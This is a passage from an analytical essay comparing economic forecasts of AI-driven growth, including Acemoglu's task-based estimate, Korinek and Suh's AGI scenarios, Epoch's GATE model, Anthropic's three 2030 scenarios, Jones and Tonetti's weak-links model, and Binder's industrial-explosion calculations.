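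Even with updated inputs, this method cannot produce a forecast of explosive growth. If AI could affect half of all tasks, firms used it 60% of the time, and it cut labour costs by 55%, the formula would give a gain of 9.4%, or less than 1% a year over a decade. Even if AI did all human work for free, the formula would give a one-time gain of 57%. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it is unreliable for the large changes that believers in explosive growth expect.

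The method also leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the EA Forum, calls this the method's biggest problem, because Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy. According to the essay, even a modest change, such as wider use of computing in research, could double productivity growth. The objection is fair if Acemoglu's figure is a forecast of AI's total effect, but less so if it estimates only the effect of cheaper office work.

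### Korinek and Suh: 18% a year

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, start from the opposite end and ask what happens if AI eventually does everything. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Output is

Y = A × [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

- **y(i)** is the amount of work done on tasks of complexity i.
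- **Φ(i)** is the share of tasks with complexity no greater than i.
- **σ** is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, here below 1.

Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and people must do the rest. This level rises exponentially as computing improves.

The growth forecast depends mainly on the shape of Φ. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, each doubling of the automation level might leave 80% of the remaining tasks for people. After ten doublings, people would still do 11% of the original tasks, and their share would never reach zero. If instead the hardest human task is 1,000 times as complex as today's automation level, ten doublings would automate every task. Korinek and Suh defend the second possibility by noting that the human brain has finite computing capacity.

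The simulated economy grows about as fast as rich countries have over the past century if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be. If there is a limit and machines reach it in 20 years, growth rises roughly tenfold, to about 18% a year by Cunningham's account, and wages fall by about 85%. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) confirms that the distribution of task complexity is the key difference between the scenarios.

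The 18% must be the rate that growth reaches as automation nears completion, not the average over the simulation's 20 years. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes the result as a more than tenfold rise in output. A tenfold rise over 20 years averages 12% a year, whereas growth of 18% a year would multiply output by 27.

Faster automation also doesn't raise the final growth rate much. In a second scenario, machines can do everything within five years, and output then grows about 19% a year, doubling every four years. Once machines do all the work, the economy behaves like the AK model, so faster AI progress mostly makes the boom start sooner.

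These dates come from outside the model. In 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton guessed that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, and Korinek and Suh simulated both ends of the range. They treat computing as the main obstacle to automating physical work, so expensive motors and clumsy robot hands never delay automation in their model. Their forecast is best read as an estimate of how fast output would grow if Hinton were right and machines could do every job.

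### GATE: 30% a year by 2035

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) tries to calculate the speed of automation instead of assuming it. The model, from Epoch AI, runs in a loop:

1. An imaginary planner decides how much of the economy's output to invest in chips, data centres and AI research.
2. This investment raises "effective compute", the amount of computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
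3. More computing power for training lets AI do more kinds of task, and more computing power for running it supplies more digital workers for each task.
4. Output rises, and the planner can invest more.

Under the model's default settings, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035. Cunningham quotes Epoch AI's statement that growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. He also quotes a figure of 12% growth at 40% automation, presumably from a run with more cautious settings. So even within one model, growth at a given level of automation can vary, depending on how quickly automation is increasing and how many digital workers the economy has.

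The forecast depends heavily on the model's planner, who in the basic version knows how AI will develop, ignores stock market fashions and invests whatever would do most for people's consumption over time. For 2025, that investment comes to about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output. Actual AI investment that year was a small fraction of this, so the economy has already departed from the model's path to 30% growth by 2035. The model includes costs of expanding too fast, and users can add uncertainty about AI progress, which would probably reduce investment.

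Other simplifications could make GATE's forecast too high or too low. The model has no separate category for manual work, doesn't include the creation of new tasks for people, and treats the amount of computing as the main determinant of AI's abilities, ignoring shortages of data. These choices probably make growth too fast. But GATE also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI. Its AI scientists improve chips and software but not other technologies, such as batteries, which could make the forecast too low.

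### Aschenbrenner's 30%

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that economic growth could reach 30% a year or more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the essay as predicting that larger computers and better algorithms will lead to AGI by 2027–2030. Aschenbrenner then expects AI to improve itself, automate all labour and design factories run by robots.

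The essay has no growth model, so readers can't trace its 30% growth figure to particular inputs. In the last section's AK example, 30% growth required machines that produce output worth their cost in eight or nine months. Aschenbrenner expects rapid technological progress, which would loosen that requirement.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a dispute about such scenarios. Supporters say a detailed scenario forces critics to identify the step they reject. Sceptics answer that a scenario can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. For example, if each of five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. This lowers the probability of a particular date and route more than that of fast growth in general, which could come about in other ways.

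### Anthropic's three scenarios

The most detailed recent attempt is the paper by Korinek and colleagues, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It uses the same basic formula as Acemoglu,

rise in TFP ≈ labour share × m × d × a,

where **m** is the share of work that AI can affect, **d** is how often people actually use it for that work, and **a** is the gain each time, measured as the logarithm of the fall in cost. They solve the full model exactly, because the approximation becomes inaccurate for large changes.

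By their estimate, m was 14% and d was 10% in mid-2026, so AI was involved in 1.4% of work. The scenarios start from these values and differ in how far AI progresses by January 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for that work (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (m × d) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
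| Fall in cost when they do | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **TFP, compared with no AI** | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| **Capital, compared with no AI** | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| **GDP, compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth in the year to January 2030** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Unemployment** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

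The modest scenario produces almost exactly the same TFP gain as Acemoglu's, but by 2030 instead of the mid-2030s. The extreme scenario's gain is about 20 times larger because each of the three inputs is two and a half to three times as large, and the formula multiplies them. Reducing any one of these inputs to its modest value cuts the extreme scenario's TFP gain from 13% to between 4% and 5%.

GDP rises more than TFP because firms need machines to do work that people used to do. In the extreme case, the extra capital contributes more to output than the productivity gain itself. The GDP gain therefore depends on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what its owners can charge for it. If it grew by only 1%, GDP would end up 21% higher instead of 32%. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return,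 GDP would end up 43% higher.

The extreme scenario's 15.4% growth rate is for a single year. (The paper measures growth in logarithms, and 15.4% is equivalent to an ordinary increase of 16.6%.) From mid-2026 to January 2030, GDP rises by 40%, which averages about 10% a year. Automating cognitive work could not sustain such growth indefinitely, because AI in this model can at most do all of that work, which is about 62% of the total. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, mainly because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

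In the extreme case, total labour income is only 0.5% higher than it would be without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Compared with a world without AI, wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in other jobs, such as construction, because workers there have become relatively scarce.

Research adds very little. Korinek and colleagues assume that research spending is a share of GDP, so an economy that is 32% larger does about 32% more research. In the long run, that raises the stock of ideas by about 10%, but the gain takes decades and is only 0.6% by 2030. They expect this to be an underestimate, and more than one outside economist told them the same.

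The paper leaves out many other things:

- **Robots.** AI affects only cognitive work.
- **Self-improving AI.** Discoveries do not make AI better in the model. Korinek and colleagues describe the gains from self-improvement as "hard-coded" into a, which they choose in advance.
- **Ordinary technological progress in machines.** Tasks that machines already did before 2024 do not become cheaper.
- **Booms, crashes and shortages of demand.** Layoffs do not reduce spending, and the construction of data centres does not increase it.
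- **Government policy and catastrophes.** Nobody regulates, retrains workers or starts a war.
- **Uses of AI at home.** These largely fall outside GDP.

The first three omissions probably make the extreme scenario's growth figure too low for a world with very capable AI. Leaving out crashes and policy responses could easily make it too high, especially since nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed in that scenario.

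Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so Anthropic is not forecasting 15% growth. They say current data cannot rule out any of the scenarios, and almost all the differences between them appear after 2027. According to Anthropic, some economists who read an early draft thought the extreme case was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated effects that are already visible.

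Anthropic also sells AI, and would benefit if investors and customers expected AI to transform the economy. The paper measures the spread of AI partly by use of Anthropic's own product, and its authors used Claude to help with research and writing. But the outside economists who commented on the paper, without endorsing it, included Acemoglu and Moll, who both doubt the high forecasts. Anyone can also change the inputs in an online version. Any bias is more likely to be in the choice of scenarios than in the calculations; for instance, none of the three scenarios has AI falling short of investors' expectations.

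The paper also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what they expected from AI and fed their answers into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. (Anthropic's public summary gives 10%.) The middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19%. These results show what people's beliefs would imply for GDP, but they are little evidence of whether those beliefs are right.

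### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

The US Federal Reserve has begun a similar exercise. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* describes a task force on productivity and jobs set up under the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh. EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* reports that Warsh outlined three possibilities in remarks published on 26 November 2026, and stressed that they were illustrations, not forecasts.

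In one of the Federal Reserve's scenarios, AI raises productivity, workers and owners both benefit, and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In another, growth is faster but automation raises unemployment. In the last, AI falls short of expectations after heavy investment, share prices fall, and the economy slows. Anthropic's scenarios don't include one in which enthusiasm for AI leaves the economy temporarily worse off.

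The chair thought "super intelligence" might differ from electricity and the internal combustion engine because it could itself help produce ideas. If so, growth could stay well above its long-run average. The scenarios show which outcomes the central bank takes seriously, but EconoTimes reports no growth rates for them, so we can't tell how large the bank thinks the gains could be.

### The forecasts compared

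| Forecast | Tasks automated | Speed of adoption | Research feedback | Substitutability between tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | Ten years | None | Does not matter for small changes | TFP up 0.71% in total |
| Korinek and Suh, main AGI case | All | 20 years | None in the main simulations | Low | About 18% growth a year |
| GATE, default settings | Most within two decades; growth may pass 20% at 30% | Set by a planner's investment | AI chips and software only | Users can adjust it | 30% growth a year by 2035 |
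| Aschenbrenner | All | AGI by 2027–2030 | Strong, but without equations | Not stated | 30% growth a year or more |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2%, plus 2% where AI assists | By 2030 | Very weak | Low (0.5) | GDP up 1.6%; growth of 2.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 9%, plus 3% | By 2030 | Very weak | Low (0.5) | GDP up 8.3%; growth of 5.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 27%, plus 3% | By 2030 | Very weak | Low (0.5) | GDP up 32.4%; growth of 15.4% |

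Some of these results are total gains and others are annual rates, so they can't be compared directly. Acemoglu's 0.71% covers ten years, while Korinek and Suh's 18% covers one. AI Frontiers describes the difference as 25-fold, but measured per year it is about 250-fold.

AI Frontiers traces the disagreement to three questions: which tasks AI can do, how quickly institutions will let people use it, and whether it can automate innovation. The first matters most in these models. Korinek and Suh use the same production equation in all their scenarios and keep the difficulty of substituting one task for another constant. Growth rises from ordinary rates to 18% a year when they assume that machines eventually do every task instead of always leaving some undone.

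When AI does only part of the work, the growth rate depends mostly on how quickly the gains arrive. GATE's growth of more than 20% and Anthropic's extreme scenario both involve AI doing about 30% of tasks. If Anthropic's 32% gain in GDP took 30 years instead of a few, it would add less than one percentage point a year to growth.

Innovation matters less to these forecasts than the debate about an intelligence explosion suggests. Korinek and Suh reach 18% growth without any research by AI, and GATE reaches 30% with AI doing research only on AI itself. Adding broader research could raise these figures a great deal. By changing the assumptions, Korinek has helped produce estimates ranging from a 1.6% gain in GDP to infinite output within six years, in the simulation described in the last section.

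### Where superintelligence enters

None of the numerical models has a variable for superintelligence. In Acemoglu's formula, even the best possible AI can only reduce the cost of a task to zero, a saving of 100%. In Korinek and Suh's model, further gains in AI capability don't increase growth once AI can do the hardest human task. In GATE, AI workers can become more efficient and more numerous, but they still do tasks from a fixed list of human work.

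Under these assumptions, even infinitely productive AI would raise TFP by a large but finite amount in Anthropic's model, because people would still do the rest of the work. If AI in the extreme scenario were infinitely productive at the 30% of work it does, the exact formula would give a TFP gain of 49%, compared with 13% in the published scenario. If it were infinitely productive at all cognitive work, TFP would rise 2.6-fold.

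Superintelligence can affect these forecasts only through their inputs. In Anthropic's model, someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 might choose a larger m and a faster rise in a, but someone who finds the concept meaningless could choose the same numbers for other reasons. If a superintelligence invented a cheap source of energy or a robot that could build houses, none of these results would include the effect unless a modeller added it.

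## Tasks that AI does not automate

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that any growth explosion will probably be slow because of the tasks left to people. Jones calls these tasks "weak links" because they limit total output even when other tasks are automated. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, and it can invert a matrix almost instantly. Economists are not 100 million times as productive, since someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

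Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era. According to *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of the article, Jones has worked for Anthropic since 30 June 2026, but the company made contact only after the article was in proofs.

### An economy with 100 tasks

Economists usually describe weak links with the kind of formula that Korinek and Suh use, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If y(i) is again the amount of work on task i, and all tasks are equally important, output is

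Y = [average of y(i)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

If σ, the elasticity, is 0.3 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, firms use about 3% more of it, relative to the other. At a σ of 1, the formula becomes the multiplicative kind in the Solow model. As σ approaches zero, output depends only on the scarcest task. At 0.5, both exponents equal −1, which gives

Y = 1 / (average of 1/y(i)).

Suppose 100 workers each do a different task and produce one unit, so output is 1. AI then learns to do 50 of the tasks in unlimited amounts for free. For those tasks 1/y(i) is zero, so the average of 1/y(i) across all tasks falls to 0.5 and output doubles. This assumes the 50 displaced workers add nothing. If they instead move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks gets two workers, the average falls to 0.25, and output is four times its original level.

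| Tasks that AI does for free | Output if displaced workers stay | Annual growth over ten years | Output if they move | Annual growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 4 times | 15% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 100 times | 58% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 10,000 times | 151% |

After the ten years, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, unless AI automates more of them.

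Automating the last few tasks raises output the most. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output quadruples each time the number of human tasks halves, so automating 5 of the last 10 tasks has the same proportional effect as automating the first 50 of 100. A system that beats people at 90% of tasks and one that beats them at 99% might both count as superintelligent under a loose reading of "virtually all", but in this example output would be 100 times higher with the second system.

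Explosive growth is still possible for a while despite weak links. In this example, growth of 30% a year would require AI to take over about 12% of the remaining human tasks every year, or 17% with a σ of 0.3. After ten years, people would still do 27% of the original tasks in the first case and 16% in the second.

Real machines cost money, however. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that a firm replaces a worker as soon as a machine can do the task at the same cost. The switch itself saves nothing, so it doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

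### What past automation implies

To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in the US economy and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated roughly 2% of the remaining tasks each year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as fast at the tasks they already did.

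Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future in two ways. In both, automation helps to produce new ideas, which lead to more automation.

| | Machines improve as they have in the past | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual improvement compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
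| Income per person compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| When output reaches infinity | After 2100, if ever | Before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

These estimates are still changing. In the January version by Jones and Tonetti, income on the slower path is 19% above trend in 2060, compared with 13% in the March version shown here. In slides from May 2026, Jones put it at 15% and raised growth on the faster path to 13% by 2040.

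If machines can never do the last 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. But on the slower path, growth looks the same in both cases for 75 years, because firms still have plenty of tasks to automate. We would therefore learn little about growth this century from proving that kindergartens will always need human teachers.

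The slower path is also surprisingly close to an explosion. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it:

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth rate of output.

Growth explodes if Φ (phi) is above 1. If each year people improve by 0.5%, firms automate 1.7% of the remaining tasks and output grows by 3%, and if σ is 0.3, then Φ is almost exactly 1. Raising σ alone to 0.5 gives a Φ of 1.3, while lowering it to 0.2 gives 0.9. Jones and Tonetti calculate a more exact value for Φ of 0.95, at which growth never becomes infinite but does reach 19% a year after a very long time.

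The ChatGPT estimates are the least reliable part of the exercise, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledged in January. If firms had automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### How easily one task replaces another

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Gechert and colleagues (2022) reviewed many such studies and argue for an average of about 0.3. Young (2025) finds 0.4–0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5–0.7. When capital becomes cheaper, firms can respond by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves. The studies should therefore give an upper limit for σ. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones's model uses a σ of only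 0.2.

Computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to about 3%, even though chips kept getting vastly more powerful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have responded to falling prices by spending a larger share of their budgets on it. The data come from a 2024 release, though, so they miss most of the spending on AI data centres.

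The choice of σ matters a great deal when AI takes over large parts of the economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if some tasks became free and unlimited and nothing else changed. If those tasks currently account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity σ | Free software (2% of GDP) | Free cognitive labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
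| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |

The 19% gain from the first section assumes that the output of every other task stays fixed, as if the displaced lawyers and programmers stopped working. If they could all move to the remaining work and add as much there as the existing workers and equipment do, the gain would be about 78%. The 78% figure is too optimistic, since lawyers may not be good electricians and would need tools, but 19% is too pessimistic as an estimate of the gain over several decades.

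No study has measured σ in an economy where AI does most cognitive work. Given enough time, firms may also find ways around a scarce task, as furniture makers did when they left assembly to their customers. The estimates make a σ below 1 likely, but they do not justify much confidence that it is 0.3 rather than 0.5.

### Cheap goods and measured GDP

Consumers' spending shows the same pattern. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP, while those with slow productivity growth, including many services, take up more of it. A barber cuts hair about as fast as in 1950 but has to be paid enough to stay in the job, so haircuts become expensive compared with food and televisions. Aghion and colleagues conclude from this "cost disease" that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

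Real GDP reflects these changes in spending. US statisticians calculate each year's growth twice, once at the previous year's prices and once at the current year's, and take the geometric average. They then multiply the annual results together to form a chained index.

Suppose people buy only digital services and nursing care, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between them, and at first spend half their money on each. Output of digital services doubles every year, while output of nursing care stays the same. Measured at the old prices, GDP grows by 50% in the first year. Measured at the new prices, digital services make up a third of spending and GDP grows by 20%. The geometric mean of the two growth factors, 1.5 and 1.2, gives growth of 34%.

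| Year | Output of digital services | Their share of spending | GDP growth that year | GDP compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | – | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 34% | 1.34 |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 22% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 13% | 1.84 |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 4% | 2.04 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.12 |

After ten years, digital output has grown a thousandfold, but GDP, measured with a chained index, has only about doubled. An index that kept the first year's prices would rise more than 500-fold. The chained index is much more accurate here, because people with these tastes soon have more digital services than they can use but still want nursing care.

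GDP misses much of the benefit of new goods. A new product has no price in the previous year, so statisticians have nothing to compare it with. If someone would have paid $100,000 for a dementia drug and gets it for $1,000, GDP includes the $1,000 but not the other $99,000 of benefit. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research might give people several more decades of healthy life, and that such gains could matter more than anything AI does for economic growth.

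New goods can also keep measured growth high. A product that keeps a tenth of spending while its output doubles in a year adds about 8% to GDP that year. A steady supply of such products would prevent the slowdown in the table. Jones and Tonetti leave new goods out of their model, treating a tractor, for instance, as a new way to do the old task of tilling the soil. They say a more complicated version with new goods gives many of the same predictions, but they don't present its results.

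GDP would reflect some transformations much better than others. If robots built houses and power stations cheaply, growth would rise sharply, because people spend a lot on housing and energy. Free tutoring and medical advice from AI could change people's lives but barely affect GDP. This is a reason not to judge AI's importance by GDP alone, but it doesn't support a forecast of 30% GDP growth.

### Could robots remove every weak link?

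Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to need people for at least several decades. Their examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks are necessary for growth, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, once general-purpose robots can do the essential human work, things like energy will limit growth, and it will hardly matter how well machines can substitute for people.

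Jones's own model supports that last step, since growth explodes in it when machines can do everything. Jones and Bayesian Investor disagree about when the robots will arrive. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's time horizons and claims that the trend extends to physical work, which is a large extrapolation from computer tasks. But the historical data behind Jones's simulations end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show a change caused by recent AI.

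Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads the benefits of research across all tasks, when inventors have most to gain from automating whatever is scarce. *Data-Driven Automation* contains a similar mechanism. When tasks are poor substitutes in its model, capital goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps increasing. Coey also notes that Jones and Tonetti's model has no self-improving AI and no separate stock of digital workers that could grow faster than the human workforce.

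Incentives can speed up automation only if it is technically possible. Inventors have had good reasons to automate nursing and electrical work for decades, and people still do most of both. Coey argues more convincingly that AI may change how productive research is, in which case data from before 2023 are a poor guide. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's work with the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which output can reach infinity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two models differ in how fast automation advances, and theory alone cannot establish which speed is right.

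### Growth after the last essential task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers what happens once AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Restrepo divides work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work** is essential to growth. Output can't rise without limit unless this work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Possible examples are energy production, food and science.
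- **Supplementary work** is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Possible examples are crafts, hospitality and literature.

Suppose AI did some of the bottleneck tasks and left the rest to people. As computing power grew, the economy would have more and more of AI's work but the same amount of people's. At some point it would gain more by moving some computing power to the human tasks. AI therefore ends up doing at least part of all bottleneck work, and output approaches

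Y = A × (Q + H) + N.

- **Q** is total computing power, including the energy and machines that AI needs for physical work.
- **H** is the computing power it would take to replace the people who compete with AI.
- **N** is the contribution of people in supplementary work that AI leaves alone.
- **A** is output per unit of computing power.

H and N have upper limits and Q does not, so output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does the science, the growth rate becomes

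growth of Y = growth of Q × (1 + 1/β),

where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows by 15% a year and β is 3, which corresponds to returns to research of one third, output grows by 20% a year.

Restrepo finds no explosion to infinity, but this follows from assuming that computing power grows at a fixed rate. In the AK models described earlier, a richer economy builds more machines, and growth can accelerate. Restrepo's result shows that automating all essential work does not guarantee an explosion, but it does not rule one out.

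The formula also describes a distant future. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. That equals 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If computing power doubled every ten months from 2023, it would take about 14 to 19 years to match 8 billion brains. Better software could shorten this considerably.

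People could still earn wages in this economy, but no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of income would therefore fall towards zero. Restrepo shows that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI, provided people and AI do not compete for another scarce resource, such as land.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) disputes the assumption that AI can do everything. The paradox in the title is that machines often struggle with things that people find easy, such as walking. If even one essential physical task would take infinite computing power to automate, people will always be needed, however many computers exist. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that no machine can ever do the task, and the difficulty of building good robots so far is weak evidence for that. If automating the task takes a very large but finite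 amount of computing power, a growing economy will eventually have enough.

### Work that people want from people

Some tasks may stay with people because customers want a human to do them. Jones suggests that people may choose to value human art, music and sport. Chess fans still follow Magnus Carlsen, although Stockfish would beat him easily.

Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as it seems. Few people would insist on a human therapist if an AI could match the world's best, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. Few parents would refuse the best diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it. On this view, AI can make up for its lack of a "human touch" with more computing power.

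That argument is convincing when people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but weaker when the person involved is part of what they want. No amount of computing power would make a machine eligible for the human chess championship, and a better product could not replace a friend's visit.

Whether this demand would slow growth depends on how much people spend to satisfy it. Restrepo classes live performance and hospitality as supplementary because he thinks the economy could keep growing without more of them. But if very rich people competed for a limited number of human carers and musicians, prices could rise enough that these services took up most of GDP. If their share was 80% and their output did not grow, output of everything else would have to more than triple every year for GDP to grow by 30% a year. Most people could then earn their living by looking after and entertaining one another,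 and measured growth could be slow even though machine-made goods were almost free.

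## Physical inputs, adoption and demand

An economy in which machines could do every job would still need electricity, metal, land, permits and customers. Moll and Imas base much of their case against double-digit growth on such things. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but in their September 2026 essay they list five assumptions that must all hold before the economy does the same:

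1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, instead of on things that still require people or scarce materials.
3. Someone can afford to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

Moll and Imas think these assumptions will not all hold, so they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely and suggest 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline. Both claims cover only the next 10 to 15 years, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and find none of them decisive. They give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen by the end of the century. The two positions are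 compatible, because a 15-year delay would prove Moll and Imas right and hardly affect Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate. It therefore matters whether an obstacle limits the growth rate, limits how large the economy can get, or only postpones the rise.

Moll's bet with MacAskill tests a narrower claim than the essay does. Steady growth of 12% would refute the essay, but MacAskill's side would still lose, because it needs 15% growth within a single year by the end of 2033. One year of such growth would win them the bet even if stagnation followed. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), only humans count as "persons", in case statisticians ever add AI systems to the population. Imas has no stake in the bet, and Andrew Ho, not Moll, is staking $200,000 of the $240,000 against fast growth.

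The five conditions are less demanding than their number suggests because they are not independent. AI that could automate research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too. The fifth may not be necessary, and the fourth looks easier to meet than the others. An attack that stopped a tenth of the economy for a month would reduce that year's GDP by less than 1%, so attacks would have to be far larger or more frequent to cut growth from 15% to 5%, unless fear of them kept firms from using AI at all.

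### How fast machines can build machines

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes no research and no new technology beyond what it takes to replace workers. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium, and what buildings and equipment each industry has. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which all these industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made.

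In a more detailed series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he adds the obstacles one at a time. The table converts his continuous rates into ordinary annual growth.

| Obstacles included so far | Plants run today's hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None; labour is free | 84% a year | 134% a year |
| Cost of robots and chips | 75% | 120% |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 67% | 101% |
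| Delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings | 57% | 80% |
| Households consume part of the output | 26% | 38% |

The growth rates in the first rows are much higher than an AK model would suggest. With the output-to-capital ratio of one third used earlier, reinvesting everything gives growth of only 28%. Binder's rates are higher because a large part of today's capital consists of houses, shops and hospitals, which an economy directed at expansion would not need to build. The last row matters most for forecasting actual growth, since no country reinvests everything. Its values fall on either side of the 30% threshold, so the physical calculation only narrowly supports explosive growth. However, Binder estimates in a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that better production methods would roughly double the maximum rate.

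The cost of robots matters more than Binder's article implies. He assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000. At that price, it would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. Most humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. In Binder's figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, though he writes that even this increase would not affect growth significantly.

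Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar result with a much simpler model, also without technological progress. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where c is the cost of the hardware that replaces one worker and s is the share of output that people save. They estimate that computing power equal to a human brain costs about $15,000, so saving 20% of output would be enough. A $30,000 robot body for every worker would raise the required rate to 43%, more than double the share of output that US businesses and households now invest. And if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing as they assume, which is well within the range of expert guesses, the economy would have to save everything.

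All these rates apply to an economy that already consists mainly of automated heavy industry, which the US economy does not, and the US makes too few machine tools to change quickly. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition, using energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size. If the country saves half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Those figures imply average growth of about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and then doubles roughly every year.

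Binder assumes that a planner always invests in the right industries and that a full set of automated techniques is available on the first day. Real investors would make mistakes, but they would probably also have begun building robots before AI could do everything. Even under his assumptions, automation would have to be complete by about 2030 for energy production to double before the bet ends.

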